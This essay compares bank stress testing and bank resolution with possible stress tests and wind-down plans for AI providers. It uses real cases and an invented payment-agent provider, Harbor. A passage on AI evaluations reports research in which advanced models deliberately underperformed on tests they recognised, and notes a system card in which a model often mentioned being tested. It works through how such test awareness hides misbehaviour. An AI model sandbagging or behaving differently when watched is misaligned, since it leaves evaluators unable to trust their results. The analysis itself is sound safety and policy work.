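The fall of 4 percentage points determines how much capital the bank must then hold. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who was at the Treasury during the first test, explains the rule in a 2025 speech, *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*. Since 2020, each large bank has had a stress capital buffer equal to the fall in its capital ratio plus a year of planned dividends, with a floor of 2.5 percent. If the invented bank plans to pay $2.5 billion in dividends, or half a percentage point, its buffer is 4.5 percent. Adding the basic minimum of 4.5 percent brings its requirement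 to 9 percent, or $45 billion, before any G-SIB surcharge. The bank has $60 billion, so it passes. If its capital fell below $45 billion, it would face limits on dividends and bonuses.

### Why the 2009 test restored confidence

In early 2009, the 19 largest American bank holding companies all met the legal capital standards, but investors still didn't trust them. Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, explained in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) that investors expected heavy losses and were unusually unsure how heavy they would be.

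More than 150 examiners and analysts spent ten weeks on the test. Each bank estimated its losses and income for 2009 and 2010 under two scenarios, one matching forecasters' expectations and one considerably worse. Supervisors challenged these estimates, compared them across banks and checked them against their own models. They then calculated how much capital each bank needed up front to meet two minimums at the end of 2010, even in the worse scenario. Common shareholders' money had to be at least 4 percent of risk-weighted assets, and a broader measure of capital at least 6 percent.

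*The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Federal Reserve, 2009) estimated that the 19 firms could lose about $600 billion. They would lose 9.1 percent of their loans over two years, a higher rate than American banks had suffered even in the worst years of the 1930s. Nine firms had enough capital. The other ten were $185 billion short at the end of 2008 but had since covered $110 billion, mainly by selling assets and restructuring their capital. Supervisors gave them six months to find the remaining $75 billion.

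Supervisors normally keep examination results secret, and some Federal Reserve officials feared that publishing these would harm the weaker banks. An investor who learns that a bank is $10 billion short, and that nobody will provide the money, has good reason to pull out. But the Treasury had promised to supply whatever capital the banks couldn't raise privately, so a bad result showed how much help a bank might need, not that it would fail. In a speech that ForexLive published, Federal Reserve governor Daniel Tarullo said the results reassured investors because of this promise, because investors found the results credible, and because many had feared worse.

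Nine of the ten firms raised their capital privately, according to GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010). The tenth, the car lender GMAC, got its capital from the Treasury through a different program from the one created to back up the test. The Treasury never used that backup program, which suggests that a promise of public money can help firms raise capital privately if investors believe it.

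It's hard to separate the test's effect from that of the government's other measures, which included guaranteeing bank debt and lending to banks on a huge scale. Critics also said the worse scenario wasn't severe enough. The banks' losses in 2009 were mostly below the estimates. They lost 1.9 percent on ordinary mortgages, compared with 3.5 to 4.25 percent for half of the two-year estimate. Their credit card losses were slightly more than half of the two-year estimate for cards.

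### What later tests achieved and missed

Banks have much more capital than they did in 2009, partly because of the stress tests and partly because of stricter capital rules. Bernanke (2013), in *Stress Testing Banks*, reported that common capital at 18 of the largest firms had doubled in four years, reaching 11.3 percent of risk-weighted assets by the end of 2012. Because the tests put every bank through the same scenario, they also show how one shock would affect all of them.

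Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 before it had taken a stress test. It had about $209 billion of assets, but it had grown so fast that its first test was not due until 2024. The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Most of the deposits were above the insurance limit, and customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day.

The test might not have caught the problem anyway. The 2022 and 2023 scenarios included a recession with very low short-term interest rates, as is usual in recessions. Low rates make existing bonds more valuable, so Silicon Valley Bank's bonds would have looked like a strength. A capital test also shows little about how fast depositors might leave. Bernanke had warned in 2009 that the test left out such liquidity risks, along with operational and reputational ones.

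The Federal Reserve has since tried other scenarios, including one that combined high inflation with a recession, without using them to set capital requirements. But the main test still doesn't measure contagion, the extra losses when several large banks are in trouble at once. Barr (2025) argued in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that supervisors should compensate by making cautious assumptions elsewhere.

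Banks have also found ways to do better on the test without becoming safer. In the late 2010s, some bought short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and buying them cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn, the banks would have had to keep renewing the contracts, which would have become unaffordable. Supervisors eventually stopped this.

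### Should banks see the test in advance?

In December 2024, banking groups sued the Federal Reserve, arguing that it should publish its stress test models and scenarios and let the public comment on them. Their complaint was reasonable, because the test sets a legal requirement that can cost a bank billions of dollars, and the bank can't fully check the calculation. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) proposed opening the models and scenarios to public comment.

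Barr voted against the proposal, comparing full disclosure to handing out exam questions beforehand. Banks could move into assets the models treated too leniently, and if they all chose the same ones, the test would create a new common exposure. Banks would also object to anything that raised their requirements and keep quiet about errors in their favor. Barr calculated that three of the revised models would have made banks' post-test capital look about $115 billion higher in 2024 or 2025. The Federal Reserve expected changes to its model of banks' income to offset most of this, but Barr doubted that the offset would last.

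GARP (2026) reported that supporters answered that supervisors could watch for gaming in their regular examinations. This worked with the recession contracts, but only after banks had used them.

While the Federal Reserve considered the comments, it froze the banks' buffers until 2027. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, dissented because the requirements would no longer reflect the banks' current risks. In the June test, the banks' total capital fell by less than in any test since 2020, according to Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*.

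The Federal Reserve adopted the changes on September 30 by six votes to one and will take comment on the scenarios and models each year (Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). From 2028, it will also average each bank's two latest results. The Federal Reserve estimates that the changes will make requirements about 50 percent less volatile from year to year, according to a Chinese news report (鲍, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*).

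Arithmetic gives the same figure for averaging two years' results. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be a bank's results in three consecutive years. The average moves from (x₁ + x₂)/2 to (x₂ + x₃)/2, a change of (x₃ − x₁)/2. If the results vary independently around the same level, x₃ − x₁ is typically as large as the change between consecutive years, so averaging halves the movement. But when a bank becomes riskier, its requirement reflects only half of the increase in the first year.

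Barr would rather stop using the test to set capital requirements, and raise those requirements in other ways to compensate. Supervisors could then change the scenarios freely and keep the models private. This is a useful precedent for AI, where a test that automatically set a costly requirement would probably be challenged in court too. An AI regulator could publish what it measures and the standard it expects, but keep the details of each scenario secret. Some practice before the test would be welcome, because rehearsing makes a company better at restoring its service, whereas buying a temporary hedge does not make a bank safer.

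### Testing whether a bank can recover

The Bank of England's 2022 cyber stress test assumed that an attack had corrupted the data behind retail payments. Participating firms had to work out how they would respond and whether they could still complete payments by the end of the day they were due. The test was exploratory and had no pass or fail result.

The most useful lesson from the Bank of England's cyber stress test was that restoring service as fast as possible can be the wrong goal. If a bank reconnects before finding all the corrupted records, it may send false payments to other banks. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee accepted that trying to meet the recovery deadline could sometimes do more harm to the financial system than missing it.

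The European Central Bank ran a larger exercise in 2024, telling 109 banks to assume that their defenses had failed and an attack had damaged the databases of their main computer systems. All of them completed a questionnaire and supplied documents, and 28 also had to run a real recovery test and receive a visit from supervisors. The exercise covered how the banks would manage the crisis, inform customers, keep essential work going and restore data from backups.

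The central bank found that the banks had plans for response and recovery but needed to improve them. Some had to prepare for more scenarios or better understand their dependence on outside technology suppliers. Supervisors used the results in their yearly reviews of each bank but did not turn them directly into capital requirements.

The recovery tests at the 28 banks are the best part to copy, because a questionnaire can't show whether a backup works. But both exercises tested banks, so they showed what a bank would do after a failure, not whether its supplier could fix it. Britain's rules for critical third parties partly fill that gap by requiring suppliers to test their own services.

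### Four scenarios for an AI provider

A test for AI providers could use the same scenario for every provider, as the bank tests do, and include practical exercises, as the cyber tests do. It would need several measures, because a provider that restores its service quickly may still protect its models poorly. The table shows one possible design.

| Scenario | What the provider must do | Main measure |
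|---|---|---|
| Its main data centers are unavailable for three days | Restore critical services elsewhere and help customers switch | Hours to restore service; share of critical customers who can switch within a day |
| An update has a dangerous flaw | Find the flaw, withdraw the update and restore a safe version | Hours from the first error to withdrawal; share of critical customers running safely a day later |
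| An intruder tries to copy a model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work | Detect and stop the copying | Share of the file copied before the provider stops it |
| Investors withdraw and the provider can't raise new money | Keep critical services running while customers leave | Days of service it can pay for, compared with the days customers need |

Mehta proposes testing his own system of AI oversight with exercises such as an attempted theft by an insider or sabotage of a training system. He would measure how long it takes to assess an incident, how widely people adopt the remedy, how long an intruder stays undetected and how good the disclosures are. He has not run such an exercise, so nobody knows yet what a good result would be.

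The first scenario is a three-day outage, which would be severe but plausible, since the Amazon failure of October 2025 lasted about 15 hours. Harbor, the invented provider of payment agents, could claim that all its customers have a backup. Regulators would do better to pick 40 critical customers and ask them to run real work on their backups. If six managed it within a day, the success rate would be 15 percent, though with a sample this small the true share could plausibly be from about 7 to 29 percent.

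The harm from the flawed update depends on how long the provider takes to notice it and then to withdraw it. Suppose Harbor's agents make 50,000 payments an hour and an update sends 0.2 percent of them, or 100 an hour, to the wrong account. If Harbor takes six hours to notice and four more to withdraw the update, 1,000 payments are misdirected. Noticing within an hour would cut that to 500. The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw copies that others have downloaded, so its test would have to measure how fast it could warn them.

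Theft needs a different kind of measure, because a provider can't recover a secret once someone has copied it. A one-terabyte model file takes a little over two hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the provider takes a day to respond to its alarms, the thief will have finished long before. Capping outgoing traffic at a hundredth of that speed would stretch the copying to about nine days. Testers could safely attempt the same theft with a dummy file of the same size.

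Nagaraj and Lee give a reason for regulators, rather than the companies, to run this test. If attacking a shared model costs the same however many businesses use it, a more popular model is a more attractive target. The provider also has too little reason to pay for prevention, because others would bear much of the harm.

The loss-of-funding scenario is the closest of the four to a bank test. Harbor spends $3 million a day keeping its model running, and its customers need 60 days to replace it. Suppose Harbor has $150 million in cash and its revenue drops to $1 million a day. It then loses $2 million a day and can last 75 days, which is enough. If customers stopped paying, it would last only 50 days. The result depends heavily on an assumption about customers' behavior, and the provider should not choose that assumption.

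### Testing all the providers together

A provider that passes a stress test on its own can still fail when its rivals are in trouble too. Suppose three providers each have 1,000 critical customers and name the same fourth company as their backup, which has room for 1,200 additional customers. Each provider would pass a separate test because the backup could take all its customers. But if one cloud failure stops all three on the same day, the backup can take only 1,200 of their 3,000 customers, or 40 percent. Regulators would find this shortfall only by giving all the providers the same scenario at the same time and adding up the claims on each backup.

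Stress tests of AI providers would also have to be faster than the Federal Reserve's tests of banks. The Fed proposed its 2026 scenarios in October 2025 and had results eight months later. In that time, an AI provider may have replaced the model being tested. Short exercises several times a year, perhaps with little notice, would suit the industry better.

Publishing the results would be riskier than it was in 2009. If regulators announced that Harbor had only 50 days of cash, its customers and investors might leave at once and make the scenario come true. The GAO reported that some observers warned of runs on banks if regulators disclosed results without public money to back them. No government has promised to supply capital to AI providers, and such a promise would create the guarantee that many officials want to avoid.

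A regulator could instead give a provider a short, confidential period to fix a weakness, and publish only the industry's combined results during that period. Customers would still need to know how long the provider expects to take to restore service, so that they can plan their own backups. Disclosing that estimate is much less likely to cause a panic than disclosing how many days the provider has before it runs out of money.

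If a provider failed a stress test, the remedy should match the weakness, because holding more cash wouldn't make poorly protected model files harder to copy. A provider that was short of cash could add to its reserve. One that couldn't restore its service might have to stop taking on new critical customers until it passed a repeat of the exercise.

### What AI evaluations leave out

Developers already test their models extensively. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, for example by asking it to break into a practice computer network. A safety evaluation measures how it behaves, such as whether it refuses to help someone plan an attack. These tests are essential for deciding whether to release a model, but they don't show whether the company could restore its service after an outage or pay for its data centers.

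Mehta makes a similar criticism of the whole industry. Existing evaluations and company safety policies cover one model or release at a time. If someone finds a way around one model's safeguards, the same method may work on similar systems at other companies before any of them has finished its own review. He wants a central body to look for such patterns across companies.

The evaluations also have a weakness that bank tests don't share, because a model can change its behavior when it is tested. Mehta cites research in which advanced models deliberately underperformed on evaluations they recognized. A bank's managers may try to game a stress test, but the test doesn't affect how the bank's mortgages perform.

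Developers acknowledge the problem in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. In Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety lab Apollo Research reported that the model's outputs frequently mentioned being in a test. Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment, meaning whether its aims match its developer's, without substantial further experiments.

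A test can look much more reassuring than it should if the model recognizes that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of real tasks, but recognizes 80 percent of test tasks and behaves perfectly on those. Evaluators would see misbehavior in only 0.2 percent of tests. Running more tests of the same kind would make that figure more precise without bringing it closer to 1 percent. Evaluators can make tests more realistic or compare the results with records of ordinary use, but they can't be sure that the model hasn't noticed a difference between tests and real tasks.

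The four-scenario test mostly avoids this difficulty because it measures staff, equipment, contracts and cash. Whether a model can detect that it is being tested doesn't affect how long engineers take to restart a data center. The flawed-update scenario is a partial exception because the provider has to judge whether the version it restores is safe, and may be relying on the same evaluations that missed the flaw.

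### Starting from the failure

Unlike an ordinary stress test, which works out the damage from a given cause, a reverse stress test starts with the damage and looks for what could lead to it. British regulators have required banks to do this since 2010. A bank has to describe events that would make its business unworkable, then decide whether the risk is acceptable or needs fixing.

Silicon Valley Bank illustrates what the method might find. If supervisors had asked what would leave the bank unable to pay its depositors, they would soon have had to consider a fall in the value of its bonds and a rush of withdrawals by large depositors, which is roughly what happened. They would have missed this main weakness if they had asked only how the bank would fare in a recession.

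A stress test of an AI provider could start by assuming that half of Harbor's critical customers have no working payment agents for a week. For that to happen, Harbor's service must stop and the customers must be unable to replace it. A power failure, a corrupted model file or a court order could stop the service. Customers could be unable to switch because their backup runs in the same data center, has no spare capacity or has never worked with their software.

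The method suits AI because nobody can list everything that a new model might do or that people might do with it. Harbor can prepare for its newest model becoming unusable without foreseeing the exact fault. An older version, kept ready on separate equipment and already tested by customers with their agents, protects them from a bad update, a damaged file and some causes that nobody has thought of. A regulator also doesn't have to estimate how likely each cause is, which would be mostly guesswork with so little history.

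Reverse stress tests are a poor way to compare companies, because each one traces a different path to failure and they produce no common score. The results also depend on who runs the test. A company's own staff may stop at the causes they already know how to fix, so regulators would need outsiders who will keep asking what else could cause the same failure.

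## Could a failing AI provider be wound down without a bailout?

A government could probably close a failing AI provider without a bailout, but only if the provider had already arranged for someone else to run its models for a few months. American bankruptcy law can sort out the company's debts, but it doesn't require anyone to pay for the next day's computing, watch for misuse or keep careless people from getting the models. Even a plan may not be enough. Large banks have had to write plans for their own closure since soon after 2008, yet governments improvised when Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse failed in March 2023.

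### How regulators plan to close a large bank

*Title II Resolution Strategy Overview* (Murton, 2013) describes regulators' choice in 2008 as bankruptcy or bailout. Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, and the government bailed out AIG. The Dodd-Frank Act tried to make bankruptcy workable by requiring each large bank to write a resolution plan. It also gave the FDIC a backup power, known as Title II, to take over a failing financial company. According to the law firm Freshfields, the authorities can use this power only if they conclude that ordinary bankruptcy would seriously harm the country's financial stability.

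If a large bank fails, the FDIC plans to close only its parent company, a strategy called "single point of entry". The strategy depends on the bank having a parent that owns the subsidiaries that take deposits, make loans and trade. The parent deals with few customers itself, but it issues long-term bonds, and regulators require the largest banks to have enough of them to absorb heavy losses. If the subsidiaries lose too much money, the FDIC moves them into a new bridge company under its control, and they stay open (Martin Gruenberg, then the agency's chairman, quoted by Dodd Frank Update). The parent's shareholders lose everything and culpable managers lose their jobs, according to American Banker's *How the FDIC's Big Bank Resolution Strategy Has Evolved*. The parent's bondholders get shares in the new company in place of their bonds.

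The invented bank has $600 billion of loans, $400 billion of cash and government bonds, and $57 billion of capital. If it loses $80 billion on its loans, it is insolvent by $23 billion. If $60 billion of its debt is the parent's long-term bonds, turning those into shares gives the bank $37 billion of capital, or 7.1 percent of its remaining loans, just above the basic requirement of 7 percent. The old shareholders lose $57 billion, the bondholders lose $23 billion, and the depositors lose nothing.

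New capital doesn't stop nervous customers from withdrawing their money, so Title II also lets the FDIC borrow from the Treasury to keep the subsidiaries supplied with cash. The FDIC must repay the loan from the failed company's assets or, if those fall short, by charging other large financial companies. Regulators have never used Title II, so nobody knows whether it would work in a crisis.

### Silicon Valley Bank

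Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday, March 10, 2023. Most of its deposits exceeded the $250,000 insurance limit. On Sunday the authorities said they would protect every depositor there and at Signature Bank in New York, using the systemic-risk exception in Congress's 1991 law. The FDIC ran Silicon Valley Bank as a bridge bank for two weeks, then sold $72 billion of its loans to First Citizens at a discount of $16.5 billion. The bank's parent company went through ordinary bankruptcy.

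The FDIC estimated that year that protecting the two banks' uninsured depositors had cost $16.3 billion. It recovered the money through a special charge on other banks, mostly large ones, so taxpayers did not pay directly. But depositors with millions of dollars in one account learned that the insurance limit might not apply to them, so they have less reason to check a bank's health next time.

This did not test Title II. FDIC staff explained in *Why You Should Care About Title II* (2024) that the agency's older powers over insured banks were enough, and that the failed banks' structure did not suit the single-point-of-entry strategy. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers for neglecting basic risks and its own supervisors for being too slow to force a change.

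But Travis Hill, who took over the FDIC in 2025, said that bridge banks often lose value quickly and that the agency now aims to sell a failed bank within a weekend (FindKnowDo's *FDIC Acting Chair Details Overhaul of Bank Resolution Framework*). Quick sales keep customers from leaving, but they favor buyers large enough to take over a bank in two days.

### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse was a G-SIB with a resolution plan, but the Swiss authorities did not use the plan. Instead, on March 19, 2023, they arranged for its larger rival UBS to buy it for 3 billion Swiss francs. The government guaranteed part of the Swiss National Bank's emergency lending, which peaked at 168 billion francs, and promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses. The government took an enormous risk, though UBS gave up the guarantees that August and the government lost nothing and earned about 200 million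 francs in fees.

The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, also ordered Credit Suisse to write off 16.5 billion francs of its additional tier 1 (AT1) bonds, which are designed to absorb losses when a bank gets into serious trouble. The bondholders were angry because shareholders normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything, but here the shareholders got 3 billion francs and the AT1 bondholders lost everything, as WealthBriefing notes.

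Two official reviews of Credit Suisse's collapse differ in emphasis. The Financial Stability Board concluded in October 2023 that the Swiss resolution plan had been a workable alternative, and defended the international framework. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2024 that the bank's managers were mainly responsible, but also criticized FINMA for relaxing the bank's capital requirements.

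In October 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court ruled that the write-off had lacked a legal basis (*Press release regarding judgment B-2334/2023*, 2025). The court found that Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements in March 2023, so the bonds' terms did not allow a write-off. It also held that the relevant article of the government's emergency ordinance was unconstitutional (JURIST's *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful*, 2025). This was the first of about 360 cases, and FINMA (2025) said it would appeal. According to Lindemann Law, the Federal Supreme Court had suspended the ruling as of March 2026, so the bonds remained worthless during the appeal. An investment manager quoted in Insurance Journal's *Credit Suisse Bondholders Given Fresh Hope by Swiss Court Ruling* (2025) wondered who could pay the bondholders if they won.

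The Swiss case shows the risk of writing emergency powers over a weekend. Customers could still use the bank on Monday morning, but three years later it was unclear who would bear the losses. A government that wants the power to take a failed AI provider's models from its creditors should pass the law before a provider fails.

### What has to survive

When an AI provider fails, its customers need the service to continue until they have replaced it. The public also needs someone to guard the models, whether or not they are running. The table lists what meeting these needs requires and how ordinary American bankruptcy law handles each requirement.

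| What must survive | What bankruptcy law does | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Running the models | Lets the company keep operating and stops most creditors from seizing its property | Nobody has to fund the operation |
| Contracts for computing power | Lets the company keep a contract if it pays its arrears, or drop it | Money for new computing from the first day |
| Custody of the model's weights | Treats them as property to sell for creditors' benefit | A duty to choose a careful owner |
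| Security and misuse monitoring | Leaves existing safety laws in force | A duty to keep paying for it where no such law applies |
| Customers' data | Restricts sales of personal information that break the company's privacy policy | Similar protection for business secrets |
| Key staff | Limits retention bonuses for top managers | A way to make anyone stay |

Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) found virtually no bankruptcy cases that could guide a judge when an AI company fails. The best-known AI bankruptcy, that of the app-building company Builder.ai in 2025, was mostly about alleged fraud. A judge might therefore have to decide what an AI company owns while its customers wait for their service.

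Licensing rules could make it harder to sell a failed AI provider or keep it running. A bankrupt company can usually transfer a contract to a buyer even if the contract forbids it. But nonexclusive patent and copyright licenses generally can't be transferred without the licensor's consent, and some courts won't even let the bankrupt company keep such a license for its own use without consent. Courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, and in Delaware, where many large companies file for bankruptcy, follow this stricter rule. It would most hurt a company that had adapted someone else's model, since such a company often controls only its own changes (Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, 2026). A leading provider that had trained its own model could still lose licenses for data or software.

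Customers have some protection in a provider's bankruptcy if they hold a copy of the model. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* explains that a business with a license to use a model's weights can probably keep using them, because bankruptcy law counts trade secrets as intellectual property. A business that sends requests to the provider's servers has bought a service, which may not qualify for this protection. Even if it did, the right to use a model is of little use without a copy. If the provider dropped the contract, the customer could claim damages, but only as an unsecured creditor.

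The weights would probably go to whoever offered the creditors most, because the seller's job is to get the best value for them. A court can approve a sale "free and clear", meaning that earlier lenders' claims don't follow the property to its new owner. Weak security reduces the weights' value, because they count as a trade secret only if the company took reasonable steps to keep them secret. Baker Donelson points out that struggling companies have often cut security staff and spending by the time of a sale.

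Other developers may want a failing provider's records as much as its models. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* lists internal chats, customer service logs and records of human feedback as possible training material. The nearest precedent for such a sale is the 2025 bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe, which wanted to sell millions of customers' genetic data. State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission intervened, and the court appointed an official to look after customers' privacy. The court approved a sale to a nonprofit connected with the company's founder and held that state privacy laws still applied. An AI provider's business customers would have to rely mainly on their contracts to protect confidential documents they had uploaded.

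The president can block foreign purchases that might threaten national security, including purchases from bankrupt companies. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, reviews these deals. When China's Wanxiang bought the bankrupt battery maker A123 Systems in 2013, the committee approved the deal, but A123's military and government business had already gone to an American buyer. A full review can take three months, so a foreign company is a poor choice of buyer in an emergency. The committee also doesn't review purchases by American companies, even those with bad security or plans to remove a model's safeguards.

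Keeping the staff may be the hardest part of a wind-down. AI researchers get much of their pay in shares, which would probably become worthless in a bankruptcy, and rivals could hire them the same day. If the people who watch for stolen passwords and attempted misuse left first, the models could keep running without that monitoring.

### A weekend without a plan

Harbor, the invented provider of payment agents, runs out of lenders on a Friday afternoon. It has $6 million in cash, and its model costs $3 million a day to run. Harbor files for bankruptcy that evening. Its cloud provider can't cancel the contract just because of the filing, but it wants payment for any further computing.

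On Saturday, Harbor's lawyers look for an emergency loan. Potential lenders ask who owns the weights and whether earlier lenders have a claim on them, and nobody can give a reliable answer by Sunday. Two of the four engineers who know how to restart the system accept jobs elsewhere. Customers with a tested backup move to it, but most have none.

Harbor runs out of cash by Sunday night, and the payment agents stop on Monday morning. The stoppage interrupts $50 million of customers' work each day. By the time a buyer restarts the service three weeks later, customers have lost up to $1.05 billion of work. Running the model for those 21 days would have cost $63 million.

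The customers would have been far better off paying Harbor's bills themselves, at about six cents for each dollar of work. But thousands of businesses couldn't agree in one weekend on how to split the cost, and each had a reason to wait for the others to pay. Nobody had organized the payment in time, so the service failed.

### The same weekend with a plan

Now suppose Harbor had prepared two years earlier. It copied the structure of a large bank by putting its service into a subsidiary with its own staff, customer contracts and license to use the model. The parent does the research and the borrowing. The subsidiary has prepaid $180 million for 60 days of computing. An independent trustee holds an encrypted copy of the weights and updates it with every release. Another company, the named successor, has agreed to run the service for a fee and practices doing so twice a year. Customer contracts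 require 60 days' notice before the service ends.

On Friday evening the regulator starts the plan. The trustee checks that its copy matches the model in use and gives the successor access on Saturday. Security staff stay because a separate fund guarantees them a retention bonus. On Sunday the successor processes test payments with a group of critical customers, and everyone receives the 60-day notice. The agents work on Monday. The parent's creditors argue in court over what is left, but the dispute no longer affects anyone's payments.

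If the remaining customers keep paying a total of $1 million a day, the 60 days use up $120 million of the prepaid computing. Harbor's creditors can recover the other $60 million if the cloud contract allows a refund.

Debt that turns into shares, the main protection in a bank's plan, would help much less. Say Harbor owes $2 billion at 9 percent interest. Converting all of it would save about $500,000 a day in interest, a sixth of the daily cost of running the model.

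The plan has its own weaknesses. Creditors might argue that the prepaid computing belongs to them, or that the successor got the customers too cheaply. Bankruptcy courts refuse to enforce many contract terms triggered only by a company's bankruptcy. Baker Donelson reports growing interest in agreements that release a model's weights to customers if the supplier becomes insolvent, but there is almost no case law on how far courts would enforce them. A statute could settle the matter beforehand.

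Harbor's managers would be tempted to spend the reserve on one last attempt to save the company, so the regulator needs the power to start the plan while the 60 days of computing are still available. Rehearsals would have to check that the successor doesn't depend on the same data center or lender as Harbor.

### Who should take over?

The Open Markets Institute thinks ordinary bankruptcy is enough for a failing AI provider. Reorganizing a bank in court can freeze deposits that people need to pay their bills, but technology companies hold no such deposits. *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes Ramzanali making a similar point, "There's no such thing as a bank run on an OpenAI or an Anthropic." Both are right that a court can reorganize an AI company's debts without freezing the public's savings. But customers who lose their payment agents face a different problem, which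 becomes serious within days.

For banks, the institute also mentions "speed bankruptcy", in which creditors immediately become the owners of an insolvent company. This could also shorten the dispute over an AI provider. The new owners would still need $3 million a day to keep Harbor running, and they might prefer to sell the weights and shut it down.

Bankruptcy also works badly for disaster victims. Trout argued in late 2025 that a sudden liability of $20 billion could bankrupt most AI startups and leave victims only partly paid. The largest companies have grown since then. The Open Markets Institute gives valuations of $840 billion for OpenAI and $380 billion for Anthropic in early 2026, so either could probably raise $20 billion under normal conditions, but it might not find investors after its own model caused a disaster.

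A larger rival could take over fastest because it already has computing power, engineers and security staff. Hill wants this approach for banks, and the Swiss chose it. Scherer calls it a covert bailout when the government drops its usual objections to a merger to save a failing company. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026), he cites U.S. airlines, which got public money after the September 11 attacks and were later allowed to merge, leaving passengers with fewer choices and higher prices. The Open Markets Institute says mergers within an industry typically eliminate about 30 percent of jobs. Scherer, a former employment lawyer, recalls that support staff who find bugs and install updates were often the first to lose their jobs.

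A takeover also increases the harm from shared errors. With four equal providers, two randomly chosen customers have a 25 percent chance of using the same one. If one provider buys another and moves the acquired customers to its own model, the chance rises to 37.5 percent. In the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.5 within each model and none between models, the standard deviation of the average loss rises from $3.5 million to $4.3 million. Regulators could reduce this added harm by letting the rival run the failed company's model for a fixed period without owning it.

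Temporary public administration would give customers time without choosing a permanent owner. Britain did this in November 2021 with Bulb, an energy supplier with more than 1.5 million customers. A court-appointed administrator used government loans to keep Bulb running until another supplier, Octopus Energy, bought the business just over a year later. An administrator could run Harbor the same way, with public loans that the company would have to repay before its other debts. If shareholders and earlier lenders still took their losses, this would be much less of a bailout than rescuing the company.

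Keeping a big provider running while it was wound down would be expensive. Sixty days of the computing that Anthropic rents from SpaceX would alone cost over $6 billion once all of it is being delivered, although an administrator who stopped training new models would need less. The government would also need people who could run a large model. Ramzanali points to the Department of Energy's national laboratories, which already manage data centers. He also proposes that the government buy bankrupt companies' data centers cheaply, taking care not to bid up the price, and turn them into a public cloud. That could help researchers later, but it would come too late for customers who needed service immediately.

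### Nationalization

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published in August 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the two companies may be useful to the public without ever being profitable. This is because a leading model is very expensive to train and loses its value within months, while rival models are much alike and some are free. If investors give up on the companies for these reasons, Schneier and Sanders want the government to take them over rather than let them disappear.

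Schneier and Sanders would split each company in two. Research would go to something like a national laboratory under congressional oversight, and the data centers would become regulated utilities with local or regional owners. The models could then be open, free of advertising and trained only on properly licensed data. Existing shareholders and executives would get no windfall, and pay would follow civil service rules. They cite public AI laboratories in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore as evidence that governments can do this work.

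Their proposal avoids the problem of selling powerful weights to the highest bidder. The government would also pay less if it waited for the companies to fail, because the Constitution requires it to pay owners a fair price for what it takes, and a failed company is worth less. But their economic argument weakens their conclusion. If free models are only months behind and the leading models are much alike, customers can probably switch to another provider, and the public loses less when one company closes.

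Pay is another weak point. Schneier and Sanders say the companies' value lies partly in their remarkably talented scientists, but their proposal would cut the best-paid researchers' salaries and let anyone dissatisfied leave. A government that took over on those terms might get the computers and existing models but lose the people who could build new ones.

Several readers of Schneier's blog objected that the current administration could not be trusted with the technology, and one said that somebody would buy the pieces anyway. From the political right, Kyrylenko objects even to partial government ownership because it would concentrate more power in Washington (*AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, 2026). Mehta acknowledges that the central AI safety body he proposes could demand secret access to models or punish laboratories that had lost political favor.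 A government owner could do these things more easily than a regulator. Congress could limit the danger with independent directors and court review, but it would have to write those limits before the government took control.

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues for nationalizing the companies without waiting for them to fail, because he considers AI too dangerous to leave to a few rich owners. Nationalization before or after a failure would need months of work in Congress, and someone would have to keep the service running until then.

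### Copies, and the missing lender of last resort

A copy of a model's weights works as well as the original, so a model can be restored from a backup, unlike the depositors a bank loses over a weekend. A trustee can store a copy for very little money, so a provider's bankruptcy need not destroy what its customers depend on. But every copy is another target for thieves. If each storage site has a 1 percent chance of a theft in a year, the chance of a theft from at least one of three sites is almost 3 percent. The trustee can lower the risk by splitting the decryption key among several people, so that none of them can open the file alone.

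Computing power is harder to replace. When depositors run, a central bank can create money and lend it to a sound bank within hours, which is why economists call it the lender of last resort. The Swiss National Bank could supply 168 billion francs because it issues francs. No institution can create data centers that way. A loan would help Harbor only if someone had computing power to sell. If the government ordered a cloud provider to put Harbor first, other customers would lose capacity.

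AI providers could keep a shared reserve instead. Ten providers of equal size could cover the loss of any one of them if each kept spare capacity equal to a ninth of what it normally used. This would be expensive while chips are scarce, and if two providers failed together, the reserve would cover less than half of the lost capacity. Providers could reduce the cost by training models on the reserve and pausing the training when a failed rival's customers need the machines.

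Mehta sees a worse gap in the lack of any emergency tool, like a central bank's lending, that an authority could use if a dangerous model spreads. Almost everything therefore depends on prevention. His counterpart to a bank's living will is a plan for shutting a model down safely rather than keeping it running. Preparing the plan would also reveal which other systems depend on the model. He notes that Anthropic's earlier safety policies included commitments to pause or halt in some circumstances, and that the 2026 version replaced them with roadmaps and risk reports.

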